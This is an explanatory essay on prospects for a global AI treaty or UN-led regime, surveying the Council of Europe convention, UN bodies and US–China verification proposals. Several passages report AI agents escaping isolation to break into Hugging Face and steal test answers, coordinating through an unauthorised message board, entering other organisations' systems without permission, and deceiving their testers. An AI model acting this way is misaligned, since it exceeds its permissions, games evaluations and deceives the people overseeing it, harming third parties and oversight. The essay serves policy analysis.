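# Can a global AI treaty or UN-led regime be reached in time to matter, and why some technology executives advocate one

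## What would count as a global AI regime, and as "in time"

A global AI regime would be a set of rules, institutions and routines through which states jointly govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It might or might not rest on a treaty, which is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Since 2019 governments have issued many principles, declarations and codes on AI and have negotiated one treaty, which has not yet entered into force. Some UN officials, researchers and heads of AI companies now want binding rules for the most capable systems to be in place soon. Whether that is possible depends largely on what counts as a regime and which danger it must come before.

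### The systems in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change with each major release. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other products build on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of the strongest general-purpose models come from the United States and China.

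Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Lawmakers use it to set legal thresholds because they can measure it. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth as much. According to published estimates, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had crossed California's threshold by July 2026, so Schwab and colleagues treat both countries as hosting no frontier developer.

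Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. It does not exist yet, and much of the case for a treaty is about whether anyone should build it and who would decide.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capabilities could advance faster than governments can convene, let alone ratify a treaty.

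### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty passes through seven stages: mandate, negotiation, adoption, signature, ratification, entry into force and the setting up of working institutions. The only AI treaty so far, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, gives a sense of how long these stages take. The Council has 46 members and is separate from the European Union.

A body must give a mandate before treaty negotiations can begin. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the convention's mandate to May 2019, when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recognised the need to study whether a legal framework on AI was feasible. A temporary committee delivered the feasibility study in December 2020, and a successor committee began negotiating in 2022, so the preliminaries took about three years.

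The negotiation took ten plenary sessions, from April 2022 to March 2024, and delegates dealt with the contentious passages in confidential drafting meetings. The organisation's members and the EU took part, along with eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry attended as observers.

Adoption settles the text of a treaty. States may adopt it by consensus or by a vote. If a conference has agreed no voting rule, the default is two-thirds of the states present and voting, according to the United Nations' handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). At that point only the procedural clauses apply, such as those on how states join. The Committee of Ministers adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024.

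The treaty was signed on 5 September 2024 in Vilnius. Because it requires ratification, a state that signs it declares only that it is willing to continue the process, though it also takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps the official copies of several nuclear treaties. Newspapers tend to report a signature as a fuller commitment than this.

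A state ratifies a treaty when it formally accepts that the treaty binds it, and this usually has to wait for domestic politics. The European Parliament voted its consent on 11 March 2026, the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) on 21 April, and the EU formally ratified the treaty on 15 May, twenty months after signing it. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's running table of the treaty's status, showed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's.

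The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so four more are still needed. If all four had arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would have become binding on 1 April 2027.

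Even then, the institutions would have to start work. Under the Council of Europe's published text, a Conference of the Parties has twelve months from entry into force to agree its rules of procedure, and each party has two years to submit its first report. On the hypothetical calendar above, the first reports would be due by April 2029, almost ten years after the original mandate.

One case does not establish how quickly a treaty can be reached, and governments that felt directly threatened might move much faster. But the negotiators already considered this treaty urgent, and its preamble refers to the need for a common legal framework on AI "as a matter of priority".

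### Four agreements that go by one name

People who argue over "a global AI treaty" often have different agreements in mind, and an argument that sinks one may leave another untouched.

A universal UN treaty would be negotiated under the United Nations and open to all its members. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a global framework within a year. Such a treaty would give a say in the rules to states that have no frontier developer but would still live with the consequences. It would also be harder to agree on because so many governments would have to be satisfied. UN involvement does not by itself make a regime binding. In August 2025, for example, the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution rather than by treaty.

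A coalition agreement starts with a limited group and lets others in later. The Council of Europe convention is one, although its preamble describes the goal as a "globally applicable" framework. The organisation's members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the text may sign. Any other state, including China, India and every African state, has to wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation approved by every existing party. Schwab and colleagues note that no African state took part in the drafting and that Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, when the text was already final.

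A two-power deal would be between the United States and China, which have begun to talk about AI. It needs the fewest signatures and would cover most frontier development at once. Other countries would have no vote and no obligations, which would weaken the deal if their developers caught up or companies moved there.

Soft law covers declarations, codes and standards that states or firms accept without being legally bound by them. Governments can agree and amend these texts without waiting for parliaments. The best established example is the Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the Recommendation has 47 adherents, and the OECD revised it in May 2024, five years after adoption, to cover general-purpose and generative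 systems. The AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi between 2023 and 2026 also produced soft law, including voluntary safety commitments by frontier developers, as did the Paris Call of November 2026.

### When an agreement would be in time

For an agreement to come in time to matter, the states that host frontier development must have accepted binding duties before the danger the agreement is meant to prevent arises. Checks on those duties must also be working by then, so that a party that cheats runs a real risk of discovery.

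This test is deliberately demanding. Signing a treaty would not meet it, nor would ratification by 150 states if the United States or China stayed out, because the states bound by the treaty would have little AI development to restrain. Even a treaty in force among the necessary states would fall short if its inspectors had not been hired and its verification methods were unproven, because each side would still have to guess what the other was doing. Few states need to be included in 2026 because frontier training is expensive and concentrated, but if negotiations take a decade, more states may reach the frontier and need to be included too.

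What counts as "before" depends on the danger.

Misuse means people using a capable model to cause harm, for instance to break into computer systems or to develop biological weapons. Most of this damage would come from many separate incidents. A late agreement would miss the early ones but would still be useful, because it could prevent later ones. A deliberately released pandemic is the exception, because a single incident could be catastrophic.

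Military use has no single deadline either. Armed forces adopt AI gradually, in targeting, planning and the control of weapons, and states have negotiated limits on weapons they already had. But limits get harder to agree as armed forces come to depend on AI, because a military that has reorganised around a system will give it up less readily than one still deciding whether to buy it.

Loss of control is different because it sets a hard deadline, though the date is unknown. Schwab and colleagues use the term for systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist oversight, or that recursively improve themselves. In severe cases there would be no second chance, so a regime that started to work a year afterwards would be useless for this purpose. There are early signs of such behaviour. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published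 accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. An agent that oversteps in a test is some distance from a system that nobody can switch off, but people disagree about how much.

The same treaty could therefore be useful against cybercrime, late for military uses of AI, and too late for the danger that worries its strongest advocates.

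### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its broad principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Parties must ensure that people can learn about and contest decisions made with AI that seriously affect their rights, and should seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. They must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, which may include testing before first use. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI deserve a ban or moratorium, but it alone decides which uses, if any, do.

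None of this singles out the most capable models. The convention's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover both a program for sorting job applications and a frontier model, and no article sets a threshold of compute or capability that triggers extra duties. This omission follows from the drafters' purpose. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) described that purpose as applying existing human rights obligations to AI, and disclaimed any intention to regulate AI technologies "as such". The omission also fits the form of the treaty, since a framework convention states principles and leaves the detail to its parties. Stoyanova lists the feasibility study's reasons for preferring this form: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might hold back innovation.

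The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally to design the next one, quite possibly without ever coming under the treaty. Once the model is released, according to the explanatory report, the obligations extend in principle to its design and development too, but that is too late for dangers that might arise before release.

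Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and the convention lets parties choose how to cover them. Parties may apply its principles to private actors directly, as Norway and the EU have declared they will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. According to the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary. After reviewing the successive drafts, Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. She does not think abstract wording has to mean weak obligations, and she expects the principles to help develop human rights standards. That seems fair for a person contesting an automated decision about welfare benefits, but human rights law has much less to apply to when a training run has not yet affected anybody.

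The convention leaves so much to national law that it can hardly require more of frontier developers than national law does, and outside the two leading countries, national law requires little. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, six of which have signed the convention. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

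Entry into force would not bring the convention much closer to passing the test. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention relies on the parties' own reports and on oversight bodies that each party appoints at home, with no international inspectors. These arrangements are ordinary for a human rights treaty, but they would do little to help a government find out whether a rival was secretly training a forbidden model.

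### The state of play

No binding global agreement on frontier AI exists, and neither the United States nor China is bound by any treaty written for it. At the end of 2026, governments have soft law, two new UN bodies that cannot impose rules, and a human rights convention that needs four more ratifications to take effect.

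## The case for a framework under the United Nations

António Guterres made the most prominent proposal for a larger UN role at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. He asked states to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) also lists transparency requirements and help for countries that could not otherwise implement the measures. Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, Guterres also put the request more modestly, asking states to "begin discussions".

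The proposed framework would be soft law. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said three days earlier, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. So even if states met the one-year deadline, the United States and China would have no new legal duties. At most, the framework could directly produce common tests and terms that a binding agreement might later use.

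The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country some basic computing power, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Norway and Finland had launched such a call in September, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by the eve of the summit.

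Governments in Bridgetown put capacity first because many of them cannot yet test a frontier model. This shows a drawback of universal talks. As more countries take part, more of the agenda goes to spreading AI and less to restraining it. But help with capacity may also persuade poorer countries to accept restraint.

### What France and Britain told the Security Council

On 23 September, two months before Bridgetown, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained why in an essay the following month, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models had got around the barriers meant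 to isolate them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic's models had entered another company's systems without permission. Both companies had already promised to secure their models better, and Barrot concluded that the risk was serious enough for the Council to take up.

At the meeting, the heads of all three companies asked for international safeguards. Barrot compared AI with atomic energy and said that "the international community must now regulate AI". He wanted states to write the rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by Shang and Tan (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

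France also argued that AI falls within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, sets out this reasoning. The argument matters because the Council can impose legal duties on every UN member, whereas General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations.

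Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that AI executives were warning governments "in stark terms that it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as adding that "they are right". Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had announced the plan to the General Assembly the day before. In a speech reported by Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil.

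By 30 November the plan had a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

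Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

The British plan would produce one set of standards for the world, but a small group would write them. According to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so Barbados would have no seat. The G20's advantage is that its members include the United States and China, whose support Krasodomski (2026) considers essential in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House. The G20 cannot make law, so a compact agreed there would also be soft law unless governments later turned it into a treaty.

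France is also working through a smaller group instead of waiting for all 193 UN members to agree. In November its UN ambassador told the Security Council that no state or company could act alone, and presented the Paris Call as a way to reach common norms (Kilani, 2026, *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle*).

### Why the rules should be universal

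Supporters of a universal regime point out that AI risks cross borders. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Australia's prime minister supplied an example the same day by disclosing that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

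This gives every country an interest in the rules, but that does not mean every country has to help write them. A deal between Washington and Beijing that stopped such agents at the source would also protect Australians. A universal regime is therefore justified only if a narrower deal would neglect the interests of the countries left out or would not work without their cooperation.

The evidence of neglect is fairly strong. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, so the same attack could do far more damage in a poor country. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. At the summit she agreed that an AI company should have to pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs a "kill switch"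 to shut out a company's models in an emergency. She argued that the power to cut off a model "has to be a condition of the sale". Two governments whose own companies sell the models would have little reason to raise either demand.

Wider participation could also improve the tests. In a brief published the day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel reported that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test run only in English can miss those failures, and countries where people speak these languages are well placed to find them.

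Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. But he concedes that the UN and other institutions created after the Second World War are poorly equipped for a shift of power from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and he wants them reformed.

A UN treaty, however, binds only the states that accept it, even if others had a say in it. The legitimacy argument is better understood as a prediction that governments will be more willing to obey and enforce rules they helped to make. Their cooperation would matter most if frontier development spread beyond the two countries that now lead it.

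The last argument is that countries may see rules written by a few as a form of domination and resist them. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and against powers seeking "digital hegemony". In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed making agreement to the principles of the Paris Call a condition of market access. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the Call by then. Such a condition might draw the same complaint, because all other countries would face terms they had no part in writing.

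But governments that object to exclusive rules may not accept universal ones. Fu also insisted that countries should be free to choose their AI technology. Russia's representative wanted inclusive talks based on consensus, but wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Both positions are compatible with a UN that hosts discussions but sets no binding rules.

### What the UN has built so far

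The UN has two standing institutions for AI, a scientific panel and an annual forum for governments. In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding declaration adopted in September 2024, states agreed to create both. The General Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites that resolution as the Panel's founding text.

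The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members from every region, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed the names, and the Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries. The Panel's job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI.

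The Panel presented a preliminary report at the start of July 2026. It found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. This bears directly on Guterres's proposal for a testing regime. The Panel also found that models can recognise when they are being tested and can deceive their testers. It counted more than forty governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide and judged them inconsistent and rarely tested for effectiveness, according to The Next Web (2026).

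Shorter briefs on particular subjects have followed. One, published as the General Assembly opened in September, described how OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate before the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres noted that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. This is the best evidence so far that the UN reaches governments that other forums leave out.

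Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can restrain a developer. The Panel's role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026), and its reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The Panel has no authority to demand a company's records or inspect a data centre. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and places no new obligations on governments.

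### Slow consensus and the veto

The obvious objection is that the UN is too slow and too easy to block. When it decides by consensus, the most reluctant of its 193 members has great influence over the text. In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto a resolution. The American delegate told the September meeting that worries about control were no reason for new global governance. The Council's members have found it hard to agree even on a statement. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* records that when Slovenia issued one on AI and international security at the end of 2025, only three of the other fourteen members joined it.

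Defenders can reply that the UN does not always need consensus. No member has a veto in the General Assembly, and it appointed the Panel by a vote even though 72 members took no part. The Panel then delivered its first report less than five months later. The process took about 21 months from the Global Digital Compact to that report, while the Council of Europe's convention took five years from mandate to adopted text. Guterres's framework would not need ratification, so a one-year deadline is demanding but not absurd.

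The Security Council can also move quickly when its permanent members agree. In 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It bound all UN members immediately, without ratification. A similar resolution on AI is legally possible, and France's argument about jurisdiction would help justify one.

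A third reply is that a universal regime can grow out of smaller agreements. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions, a narrow US–China arrangement on AI incidents, and the UN's young institutions as developing side by side. It suggests the three might eventually come together at the UN. Barrot also expects international regulation to take time, but he considers the process irreversible.

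These replies are convincing for soft law. Within a year or two, the UN could plausibly produce common tests, a shared definition of an AI incident and a system for reporting incidents, all of which would help against misuse. The replies are much weaker for binding limits on frontier development. Getting around the veto would not help there, because a permanent member willing to block a resolution could also refuse to join a treaty. Barrot's patience is also hard to reconcile with the danger that led France to call the meeting, since rules to prevent a loss of control over AI have to be working before control is lost.

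### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after making his proposal, and in late November the UN had not yet chosen his successor. The Panel and the Dialogue should survive the change because they are based on a General Assembly resolution and the Panel members' terms run into 2029. The framework is more vulnerable because it is a Secretary-General's proposal with no mandate from states, and his successor will be in office for nearly all of the year he set for it.

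Guterres has promised to advise his successor that controlling AI is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". The successor can ignore that advice, and the permanent members of the Security Council have some influence because each can veto a candidate. A new Secretary-General who cared little about AI could let the proposal lapse, while an energetic one could get a General Assembly mandate for it during 2027. The choice of Secretary-General affects the prospects for a binding treaty much less, because the Secretary-General can convene and press governments but cannot commit them to anything.

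## The case for a verified agreement led by the United States and China

Between them, the American and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over most frontier AI developers and can impose rules on them directly, which the UN cannot do. Supporters of a deal between the two think it is the only kind of agreement that could come quickly and still hold back the most capable systems. Two groups of researchers have each worked out a detailed version. One version would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly for decades, while the other would slow progress so that superintelligence arrives in 2040.

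### Why start with two countries

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore has to cover every country eventually. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, see a deal between the United States and China as the way to achieve this. They expect the two countries together to persuade nearly all other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions where offers fail.

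The rules are also easier to change when few states decide them. The limits might need frequent revision as the technology changed, so Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in revising them, even after many have joined. The UN argues the reverse. Other countries would join late, perhaps under pressure, and accept rules that two governments had written. They would have good reason to repeat Fu Cong's complaint about cliques, although China would now belong to the clique.

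An agreement between only two countries may also be too narrow. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage over the supply of AI chips, and would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group behind the second proposal, largely accepts this. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he says that a bilateral deal cannot stay bilateral and that he would consult other countries from the start. But a deal that needs more of these countries on its first day gains less speed from being led by only two.

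### The MIRI draft: a halt with no fixed end

Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue human goals, a problem known as alignment. Scher and colleagues think a failure could kill everyone, and that even a 10 percent chance of this would justify stopping. Their draft limits how many operations developers may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
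- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

The ceiling is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would have prohibited training either one, though people could keep using models that already exist. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

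To stop anyone from training in secret, the draft forbids holding more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, while inspectors would track new ones from the factory and check what their owners used them for. Many of these methods are still immature.

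A limit on compute would not stay effective by itself, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After a little more than four years at that rate, a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no permission, would produce a model as good as a run of 10²⁴ does today. A single invention can also bring roughly two years of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

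The draft therefore bans some research as well. Scientists could no longer work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, or on anything that would help people evade monitoring, but could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. For training runs in the middle band, developers could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

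An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and the two countries would also check on each other independently. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) modelled the monitoring body on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That draft had sixteen articles and let a state request a "challenge inspection" if it suspected another of hiding a data centre.

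Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt the offending project in other ways, including, in Scher's talk, by destroying its infrastructure. Members could take the same measures against countries outside the agreement, after first imposing export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Those countries would have no legal duty to comply, so the plan would depend on the coalition's power.

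The halt would end when the agreement's members judged superintelligence safe enough to build. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including a several-year record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the solutions work. They would also want a single development project under global monitoring.

They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, much as states have done with arms control. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add more demanding restrictions as political support grows.

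The full agreement gets harder to enforce while the world works through the early stages, because chips spread, governments may build secret facilities, and algorithms improve. The draft also depends on stopping before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model existed, Scher and colleagues say, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would be far more intrusive. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had already been trained, so a limit on new training runs would not have stopped them.

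### Objections to a ban on research

Scher himself called verifying the research ban one of the "weak points" of the plan. New training methods are harder to detect than data centres, because a method can start as an idea in someone's head, while a data centre uses as much electricity as a town. Interviews and informants might expose a large programme, but they are much less reliable for detecting a small group of researchers protected by their government.

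The ban also has a political drawback. A member of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, objected in a discussion under the project's launch post that stopping researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and claims of safety. Scher and colleagues also dislike restricting research, but see no alternative. They argue that if algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, and they consider such monitoring wrong and perhaps impossible.

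Critics object that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Supporters of the agreement reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people more power than any government has ever had. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is a real prospect. Someone who doubts that would be accepting definite surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they consider speculative.

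Kokotajlo's main objection is that a complete halt would probably break down one day, and the race would then resume at full speed. During the halt, a secret project could also slowly overtake the developers who had stopped. His group designed its own proposal to address both problems.

### Plan A: a slower route to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how governments could delay superintelligence. Its recommended course is called Plan A. The project states that Plan A is a recommendation and not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The main events are as follows:

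- In 2028, AI is the leading issue in the American presidential election.
- In 2029, the new president reaches an agreement with China. AI development stops for about six months while the two countries set up monitoring.
- In the early 2030s, development resumes under a limit on capabilities, which both countries raise together.
- In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI that matches top human experts in almost every profession. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment.
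- In 2040, governments are satisfied that the problem is solved, and development continues to superintelligence.

The second pause could go on indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Although AI development is slow in the scenario, the economy still changes quickly. It grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

The deal begins with an inventory of compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

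The missing 1.5 percent of chips helps determine how long the slowdown can last. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid that many chips and devoted them all to a secret project, that project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The United States could cheat in the same way. The open projects therefore have to keep making progress and solve alignment before a hidden one can overtake them.

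### How each country would check the other

Plan A has no global regulator. American agencies would regulate American companies and Chinese agencies Chinese ones. So that neither country has to rely on the other's promises, every data centre used for training would publish its activity in real time, including how developers built their models and what values they trained into them. Conversations with customers would stay private. The trained models would also stay private, so that terrorists could not strip out the safeguards. Kokotajlo prefers publication to periodic audits because a company could misbehave between visits or fool a few inspectors, whereas rival companies would have the expertise and motive to spot a violation in what was published.

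In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use, which would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

If the deal collapsed, the years of restraint could make the race more dangerous, because both countries would have many more chips. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A therefore makes the data centres built after the deal easy to destroy, so that both sides would return to roughly their 2029 compute.

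The project recommends doing this in two ways. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada, where each country could seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory. The project calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

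### The odds its authors give it

Governments are unlikely to adopt Plan A, by the project's own estimates. 80,000 Hours reports these as a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it happens, while Friedman gives a range of 3 to 15 percent. Kokotajlo has revised his estimate since Plan A came out, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, which may explain the difference. Friedman also reports that the project puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If these figures are right, the chance that the deal is made and lasts a decade in good order is between about 2 and 10 percent.

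Even if governments adopted Plan A, Kokotajlo still expects about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He worries most that regulators would approve a dangerous system by mistake. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and its launch post is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

### Objections to Plan A

Semafor, a news site, wrote that Plan A "reads a bit like a fairy tale". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, makes the more specific criticism that the plan lacks a way to settle disputes. It points out that international agreements normally replace some of the threats and bargaining with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's do for trade disputes. In Plan A, two presidents shout at each other, and either can wreck much of the other's economy if the talks fail. This may be hard to fix, because an agreement between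 two countries has no neutral tiebreaker, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He added that even a loose arrangement with full transparency would be safer than the present race. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a way to manage AI, but it does not explain why a government would accept such a risk without knowing how disputes would end.

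Critics have raised opposite objections to the threat to destroy compute. Tom Davidson, another researcher, fears that neither country would carry it out once its economy depended on AI. One side could then break the agreement and race ahead with all the chips built in the meantime. Others fear that the threat would be carried out too readily. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that a nuclear attack shows up on radar, whereas experts would disagree about whether a dangerous AI breakthrough was under way. A country that depended less on AI might start the destruction deliberately because its rival would lose more. Friedman adds that a government expecting to lose its data centres would be tempted to strike first.

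Kokotajlo wants destruction to be painful enough that governments would use it only against something worse, and he concedes that one country might still bet that the others wouldn't go through with it. Adjusting how painful it is cannot satisfy both sets of critics, because governments would be more likely to use a milder option in a quarrel about tariffs, while a harsher one would be a less credible threat against cheating.

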